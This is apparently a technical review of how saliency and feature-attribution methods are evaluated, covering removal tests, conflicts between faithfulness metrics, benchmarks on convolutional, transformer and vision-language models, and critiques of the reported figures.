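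The winning methods suggest that AIM is biased toward absolute gradients. In a linear model, moving each feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction lowers the output by $\varepsilon\,|w_i|$, so the best possible order sorts by the absolute gradient. Replacing features with zeros instead favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input. The table fits this pattern fairly well, since Integrated Gradients or gradient times input won in half of the settings with zeros and with interpolation, and in none with AIM. Hsieh and colleagues interpret one of these differences, on spectrograms, as a sign that absolute sensitivity describes the model better, but it could equally be a result of the test itself.

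AIM needs far less computation than ROAR because it uses only one adversarial copy of each input, made in ten steps, and requires no retraining. But the evidence is limited to fairly small networks, and the researchers say their experiments do not adequately cover transformers or language models.

### How reliable the scores are

All these tests are supposed to measure faithfulness, so they should agree with each other. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They treated the scores from each image like one rater's grades for the saliency methods, and checked whether the grades agreed across images.

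Their network was a convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10 with 86 percent accuracy. They compared vanilla gradients, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge detector. Two of their scores measure the average drop in output as they replace up to 100 pixels, one starting with the most relevant pixels and the other with the least relevant. A third is the correlation between a pixel's saliency and the drop in output when only that pixel changes.

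Agreement between images was low. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which most images agreed in ranking last. An average over 10,000 images can therefore rank the methods quite precisely and still say little about which map to trust for one particular image. However, a low alpha doesn't prove that the score is at fault. If the best method really differs from image to image, even a perfect score would produce inconsistent rankings.

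The order of removal is a more serious problem. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked highest with the average colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed. Deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which ignores the network, did best, and gradient times input did worst. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps give low scores to large plain areas, where replacing pixels with the average colour removes little information. The problem with signed rankings also recurs here, because the "least relevant" pixels in a signed map are those that count against the class.

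The scores also correlated weakly with one another across images. The correlation between the single-pixel score and the score that removes the most relevant pixels first ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Two versions of the same test that differed only in whether they replaced pixels with the average colour or with random colours had correlations of 0.58 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network and one data set can show only that such scores may be unreliable, not that they always are.

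### Three tests, three winners

Better measurements would not remove all of this disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when there is no measurement error. Two of them are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The third is infidelity, which Sithakoul and colleagues used on diamond prices:

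$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input and $\phi$ is the list of saliency scores. Infidelity is low when the scores correctly predict how much each change lowers the output.

The proof is a single example with four features that are either on or off. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Infidelity switches off one random feature, while the other two scores use the two features with the highest saliency.

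| Saliency scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, so their infidelity is zero. But feature 1 has little effect without features 3 and 4. Features 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 1, so these scores have the worst sufficiency. For the same reason, removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output by 19, the largest drop of the three choices. Switching a feature on never lowers this function's output. The example proves that the tests can conflict but doesn't show how often they do in trained networks.

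Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not fully specified. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly, but a list of feature scores can mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features would be enough on their own, or that the scores predict the effect of changes. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight existing measures of faithfulness in a common form and show that they differ in which inputs they compare, which model responses they count as favourable, and how they combine the results. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding what people will use the explanation for.

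Their example is credit, where a lender in the United States that rejects an application must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the reference input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this applicant should be someone who only just qualified, since the lender's notice is meant to tell people where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers used a much stronger applicant in their illustration.

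The purpose of the notice also affects how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Testing one factor at a time would reveal this effect, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to cause the penalty, because correcting only one leaves the score unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the purpose of the notice doesn't settle which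 rule to use here.

This convincingly explains why sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree without either being wrong. It is less helpful for choosing a replacement value for images. A lender can use an applicant who only just qualified as the reference, but an engineer testing whether a classifier relied on snow has no comparable photograph.

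## Recent comparisons on image and vision-language models

Most of the removal tests on photographs used convolutional networks, so they show little about how saliency methods perform on transformers, which are now widely used in image recognition. In a preprint from August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 saliency methods to eight image networks and checked whether the methods' ranking stayed the same across networks. Every network classified the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with an exact mask of each object, and every method explained the class that the network predicted.

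### Eight networks and four families of methods

ResNet-50 is the only convolutional network among the eight. The others are transformers, which differ in how the patches of an image exchange information:

- ViT-B/16, the original design, connects every patch to every other patch.
- Swin-B restricts attention to local windows.
- PVT-v2 connects each patch to a shrunken version of the whole grid.
- MaxViT-S combines attention within local blocks and attention over a sparse grid that spans the image.
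- MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with attention.
- EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2 use linear attention, a cheaper formula without the softmax function.

Six of the methods are gradient-based in the narrow sense: vanilla gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and Gradient SHAP. Two others are Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which gives each position in a feature map its own weight. Occlusion, RISE and LIME are perturbation methods and need only the network's outputs.

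The last two methods use attention. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the classification token. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation with rules for attention layers. Both apply to only one of the seven transformers, ViT-B/16. Rollout needs a classification token, which the other six lack, and the available AttnLRP software has no rules for their kinds of attention.

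### The pointing game

The pointing game looks only at the pixel with the highest saliency. If this pixel lies inside the box around the object, the map scores a hit, and a method's score is its share of hits. The energy-based version uses the whole map and the exact mask $M$ of the object. With $s_i$ for the saliency of pixel $i$,

$$\text{energy-based score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

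This is saliency coverage with each pixel weighted by its score, so it needs no threshold. Both versions compare the map with a human annotation and therefore measure plausibility.

The boxes fill 59 percent of the image on average, and a randomly chosen pixel counted as a hit 61 percent of the time. The table gives the pointing-game scores for nine of the methods.

| Network | Vanilla gradients | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Occlusion | RISE | LIME |
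|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
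| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM ranks first or joint first on five of the eight networks, but fifth on PVT-v2 and last on EfficientViT-B2, where it scores below chance. Integrated Gradients scores 0.92 on ResNet-50 but barely beats a random pixel on four of the transformers.

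Nishankar and colleagues measured how well rankings transfer between networks by correlating the rankings for every pair. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. They conclude that rankings transfer only weakly, but much of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Without these two methods, the same scores give an average correlation of about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises to 0.87. A ranking from a convolutional network is therefore a fair guide to the other nine methods on that transformer, but it is badly wrong about Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

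A method's family is a limited guide to its score. On ViT-B/16, the perturbation methods average 0.79 and the gradient-based ones 0.71. The two Grad-CAM-type methods also average 0.71, but their individual scores are 0.93 and 0.49. Among the attention-based methods, AttnLRP scores 0.83 and rollout 0.64. Over all eight networks, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME, which belong to three different families, have nearly the same average (0.87 to 0.88).

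Small differences in the table mean little. With only eight networks, the statistical test could distinguish SmoothGrad only from vanilla gradients and gradient times input. The scores for the last five networks may also come from a smaller sample than the paper states. Of the 55 scores on these networks for methods that run on every network, 53 are multiples of 0.02. A test on 50 images would produce this pattern, but a test on 1,000 almost certainly would not.

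### Why exact masks reduce Grad-CAM's lead

On several of these networks, Grad-CAM computes a 7 by 7 grid of scores and enlarges each cell to 32 by 32 pixels. This produces a smooth blob whose peak usually lies near the middle of the highlighted region. Since the boxes are large and mostly central, the peak almost always falls inside them. A score of 1.00 therefore shows only that the peak was inside a large box every time. Gradient maps, by contrast, are speckled, so a single stray pixel in the background is enough to cause a miss.

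The energy-based score removes this advantage because any saliency outside the object lowers the score. A random map would score 0.18, the average share of the image that the object fills. Nishankar and colleagues computed the score for six methods, five of which are shown here.

| Network | Vanilla gradients | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
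| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores drop to between 0.51 and 0.60, so about half of its saliency lies outside the object. VarGrad beats Grad-CAM on three networks, ties on two and loses on three. Nishankar and colleagues call Grad-CAM's dominance largely an artefact of the boxes. That is right for the overall ranking, but Grad-CAM still leads VarGrad by 0.12 to 0.16 on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S.

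The energy-based score has its own bias, because it depends on how strongly a method exaggerates its high values. Suppose the object fills 18 percent of an image, and a map assigns a saliency of 3 to every pixel on the object and 1 to every other pixel. The energy-based score is $0.54/(0.54+0.82) = 0.40$. Squaring these values to 9 and 1 raises the score to 0.66 without changing the order of the pixels. VarGrad uses a variance, which is a squared quantity, while SmoothGrad uses an unsquared average, so the squaring may explain part of VarGrad's lead over SmoothGrad.

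Grad-CAM misses the object on the two EfficientViT networks by both scores. Nishankar and colleagues think this happens because linear attention spreads information over all positions. On 20 images, the strength of the last features varied about half as much across positions in EfficientViT as in Swin-B. A missing feature map is not the cause, since the EfficientViT networks have a 7-by-7 grid like Swin-B and PVT-v2.

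But a map that misses the object could still describe the network correctly. The benchmark's faithfulness estimate, one of its faithfulness measures, compares the saliency scores with the change in output when groups of pixels are removed. Grad-CAM scores 0.149 and 0.114 on the EfficientViT networks and at most 0.052 on the other five transformers. On MaxViT-S, where its peak was always inside the box, it scores −0.093. This is weak evidence, because the measure is noisy and showed no significant difference between the methods, but it is still a reason not to call every map that misses the object a failure.

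### Stability, faithfulness and computing time

Max-sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. Nishankar and colleagues perturbed each image three times and recorded the largest change in the map, so lower values are better. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 but 17.18 on ViT-B/16. The method calculates the weight for each position by dividing by a sum of second and third derivatives. If every patch influences every other one, these terms can nearly cancel, and dividing by a number close to zero makes the weights very large. A repeat on 100 images fits this explanation. The median on ViT-B/16 was about 2, but one image reached 523, and on MaxViT-S the method gave no usable map for 78 of the images.

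Plain Grad-CAM averages first derivatives and avoids the division. However, its score on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main test and 0.27 in the repeat, which used different code. This sevenfold difference is larger than many of the differences between methods.

Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, and RISE had the best average stability rank across the eight networks. Both produce nearly flat maps, which have little structure that could change.

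The main faithfulness measure, faithfulness correlation, did not separate the methods, with all scores between −0.072 and 0.085. Two features of the set-up probably explain this. Each trial altered only 224 features, less than half a percent of the image, which is too few to change the output much. The researchers also converted all saliency scores to absolute values beforehand, which distorts this measure when features have opposite effects. The benchmark therefore provides much better evidence about which image regions the maps highlight and how stable the maps are than about which method describes the network best.

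| Method or family | Average time for one map |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based, except Integrated Gradients | 21 to 40 milliseconds |
| Grad-CAM type | 24 to 27 milliseconds |
| Attention-based (ViT-B/16 only) | 41 to 57 milliseconds |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 seconds |
| RISE | 0.67 seconds |
| LIME | 1.5 seconds |
| Occlusion | 11 seconds |

Occlusion takes about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad and has a lower average pointing-game score. Differences of a few milliseconds are not reliable, since SmoothGrad (21 ms) appears faster than a single vanilla gradient (32 ms), which should require less computation.

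The benchmark cannot completely isolate the effect of architecture because, as Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge, the networks also differ in size, from 9 to 88 million parameters.

### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, which has more methods and many more metrics, but fewer kinds of image network. It covers 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure the simplicity of the map. Klein and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and one transformer on each of three image data sets. They also used three-dimensional scans and point clouds.

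Their main finding is that in only 44 percent of cases, on average, the faithfulness metrics agreed on a saliency method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The metrics agreed this closely in all nine combinations for Expected Gradients, another name for Gradient SHAP, and in none for occlusion. Occlusion could therefore look good or bad depending on which faithfulness metric a researcher picks. The disagreement was about equally large on all three networks, so it does not seem to come from the architecture.

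Expected Gradients was also the best method overall in LATEC. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it was unremarkable, with an average pointing-game score of 0.79 and significantly lower stability than RISE. These results do not directly contradict each other, because LATEC does not measure overlap with the object. The methods' settings also differ, because Klein and colleagues adjusted them for each data set by looking at the maps, which may have helped methods that are very sensitive to them.

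### Natural and medical images

At a CVPR 2026 workshop, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues presented *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, which varies the data as well as the network. They tested 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical image datasets, using ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They ranked the methods on six metrics and averaged the ranks.

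The best method over all data was SmoothGrad on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the vision transformer and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad came eleventh on the vision transformer. Rankings also varied with the data. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank of all methods on ImageNet (2.67) and the worst on computed tomography (CT) scans (7.78).

These results support the view that rankings depend on the network, but the averages are not very precise. Two of the six metrics have identical values for every method, so one measurement counts twice. The summary and detailed tables also give different ranks for ImageNet. On CLIP, SmoothGrad is best in the summary table with an average rank of 2.83, but in the detailed table its average rank is 5.50 and a variant of Integrated Gradients is best.

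Comparing guided backpropagation with vanilla gradients on CLIP gives an idea of how noisy the average ranks are. CLIP has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation computes ordinary gradients, and its insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet equal those of vanilla gradients. Yet the two methods have average ranks of 7.50 and 5.83 in the summary table. A gap of 1.67 can therefore separate methods that produce practically the same maps, and many of the reported wins are by smaller margins.

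Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between the vision transformer and CLIP to training, because both supposedly have the same architecture. According to their supplement, however, the ImageNet transformer used 16-pixel patches and CLIP used 32-pixel patches, and the medical tests used another model, MedViT. These differences in design could explain the result equally well.

### Small changes that leave the prediction intact

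When an image is altered, its saliency map may change because the method is unstable or because the network's prediction has changed. To exclude the second cause, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared maps only if the altered image kept its predicted class. They rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them as JPEG files. They tested LIME and three gradient-based methods (Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Grad-CAM) on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16.

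Their score averages three kinds of similarity between the two maps:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\mathrm{SSIM} + \frac{\rho + 1}{2} + J\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $J$ is the IoU of the 100 highest values in each map. The table gives the averages for ImageNet, with $\rho$ converted back to its usual scale.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation $\rho$ | Overlap $J$ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
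| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every combination of data set and network. The average order was also the same on the other two data sets, CIFAR-10 and COCO. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found that the gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients was about twice as large as the largest gap between networks for any one method. They conclude that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network. However, they tested no networks with linear attention, the type on which Grad-CAM had its worst results.

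The paper describes the rank correlations of the other three methods as moderate, based on rescaled values of about 0.6, but two unrelated maps would score 0.5 on that scale. On the usual scale, the correlations are between 0.14 and 0.21, so the order of the pixels is barely preserved. LIME ranks last only because of its SSIM score, and it does slightly better than Gradient SHAP on the other two components. The study also does not report how much LIME's maps vary between runs on the same image.

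Rotation is a questionable test here because the maps are compared pixel by pixel. A correct map should turn with the image, but it then counts as unstable. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels. That is less than the width of one Grad-CAM cell, but it completely misaligns a map with a separate value for each pixel.

It is also unclear how many images the results are based on. The paper reports that 63 percent of altered ImageNet images kept their class, but the highest shares it reports for each of the five kinds of change average only 41 percent, so the two sets of figures cannot both cover the whole experiment. On COCO, the researchers gave each network a new last layer and apparently did not train it, which makes ImageNet the most meaningful of the three data sets.

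### Where the benchmarks agree

Three of the benchmarks report the stability of individual methods on ImageNet:

| Method | Nishankar and colleagues, ResNet-50 (lower is better) | Kowsar and colleagues, ResNet-50 (lower is better) | Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, four networks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.273 | 0.575 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.887 | 0.350 | 0.457 |
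| Gradient SHAP | 0.963 | – | 0.429 |
| LIME | 1.312 | – | 0.332 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.773 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.938 | 0.000 | – |

Nishankar et al. and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rank the four methods they share in the same order, despite using different changes and scores. This is fairly good evidence that Grad-CAM maps are stable on ordinary networks, at least partly because they are coarse.

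By contrast, Kowsar and colleagues found SmoothGrad to be the least stable method on ResNet-50, while Nishankar and colleagues found it among the most stable on the same network. SmoothGrad adds fresh noise on each run unless the software fixes the noise, which could explain part of the difference. But Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies was quite stable for Kowsar and colleagues, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Their value of exactly zero for occlusion is also hard to believe. They attribute it to the fixed window, but the network's outputs can still change when the image does.

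The papers also use the word "localisation" differently. Nishankar and colleagues use it to mean overlap with the object, while Kowsar and colleagues use it for a test that restores the salient parts of a blurred image and records the prediction. This test requires no annotation and resembles the insertion test. One cannot combine the two kinds of score into a single ranking, even when the method, network and data are the same.

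### When the question alone gives the answer

A vision-language model takes an image and a text as input, such as a photograph and the question "Is there a tennis racket?" A saliency method for such a model scores both the image patches and the words. The usual removal test deletes the salient patches, keeps the question unchanged and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer drops.

In a May 2026 preprint, *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy show that deletion and insertion scores can mislead for vision-language models, which can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. If a model can answer fully from either the image or the question, deleting image patches never lowers its confidence, so even a perfect saliency map gets the worst possible deletion score. Every map, including a random one, gets a perfect insertion score because the intact question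 already gives the model full confidence.

Ky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a human-drawn box around the object, which they treat as a perfect explanation. This assumption is weak because a flat curve might also mean that the model did not use the racket. A toy example with two inputs separates the two possibilities. Let $v$ be the model's confidence in the right answer when only the listed inputs are present.

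| Model | Neither | Image only | Question only | Both | Drop after removing the image | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ignores the image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the image has no effect on either of the last two models, although one of them can use the image and the other cannot. The joint contribution tells them apart:

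$$\Delta = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{image}) - v(\text{question}) + v(\text{neither})$$

It measures the joint effect of the two inputs beyond the sum of their separate effects. For the model that needs both inputs, this is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If either input alone is enough, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, because the second input adds nothing once the first is present.

### Synergistic faithfulness

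Ky and colleagues built their metric, synergistic faithfulness, from this quantity. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the top share $k$ of the patches and of the words, according to the saliency method. One part of the metric starts with the full input and removes them:

$$D(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

The other part starts from an empty image and an empty text, written $\emptyset$, and adds them:

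$$A(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \emptyset) - f(\emptyset, T_k) + f(\emptyset, \emptyset)$$

Synergistic faithfulness is the average of both over all values of $k$:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \big[D(k) + A(k)\big]\, dk$$

A high score means that the top patches and the top words matter in combination. On 200 examples, the metric had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the Shapley interaction index, which averages the joint contribution over all sets of other features. The metric took 11 seconds per example, while the index took 281. To make the index computable, Ky and colleagues merged the top patches into one player and the top words into another, so the two calculations are closely related and should agree. The correlation shows that the metric can stand in for the slower index, but not that the metric identifies faithful maps.

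For a model that can answer from either input, the metric favours the wrong map. With one irrelevant patch and one irrelevant word added to the toy example, a map that ranks the relevant patch and word first has a joint contribution of −1 when half of each input is selected. A map that ranks the irrelevant ones first gets 0, a better score. If the model ignores the image, every map gets 0. The metric therefore suits questions that need both inputs. Ky and colleagues chose three data sets whose creators had tried to exclude questions with obvious answers, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

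Eight methods were tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B, which all have openly available weights. LLaVA-CAM and TAM were designed specifically for vision-language models. The table shows scores averaged over the three models.

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
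| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| Gradient times input | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

The attention-based methods perform best overall, and the two specialised methods do hardly better than random saliency. Ky and colleagues suspect that the specialised methods behave like object detectors, highlighting what stands out in the picture whether or not the model combines it with the question. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

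The differences are also small. AttnLRP beats random saliency by 0.029, while the scores of individual examples have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The lead is statistically significant with many examples, but the metric is of little use for judging any single map. The ranking of the three attention-based methods changes with the data set.

Attention rollout comes second here, although it barely beat a random pixel in the pointing game on ViT-B/16. The tasks and models differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, and they fit the general pattern that maps which miss the object can still reflect what a model uses. Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it gives the same map for "yes" and "no" at the point where the model chooses between them. Synergistic faithfulness does not test this limitation.

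Ky and colleagues also ranked the methods twice, once by removing and restoring image patches and once by doing the same with words. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a Kendall rank correlation of −0.06. On MMStar, whose questions demand more use of the image, the correlation was 0.50. They take this as evidence that redundancy between image and text distorts the tests. It may also mean that some methods score patches well and words poorly.

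The comparison includes no model-agnostic methods such as LIME or occlusion. Those are the methods that could in principle work on commercial models, whose weights are private, but Ky and colleagues note that many of these services also don't reveal the model's confidence in its answers.
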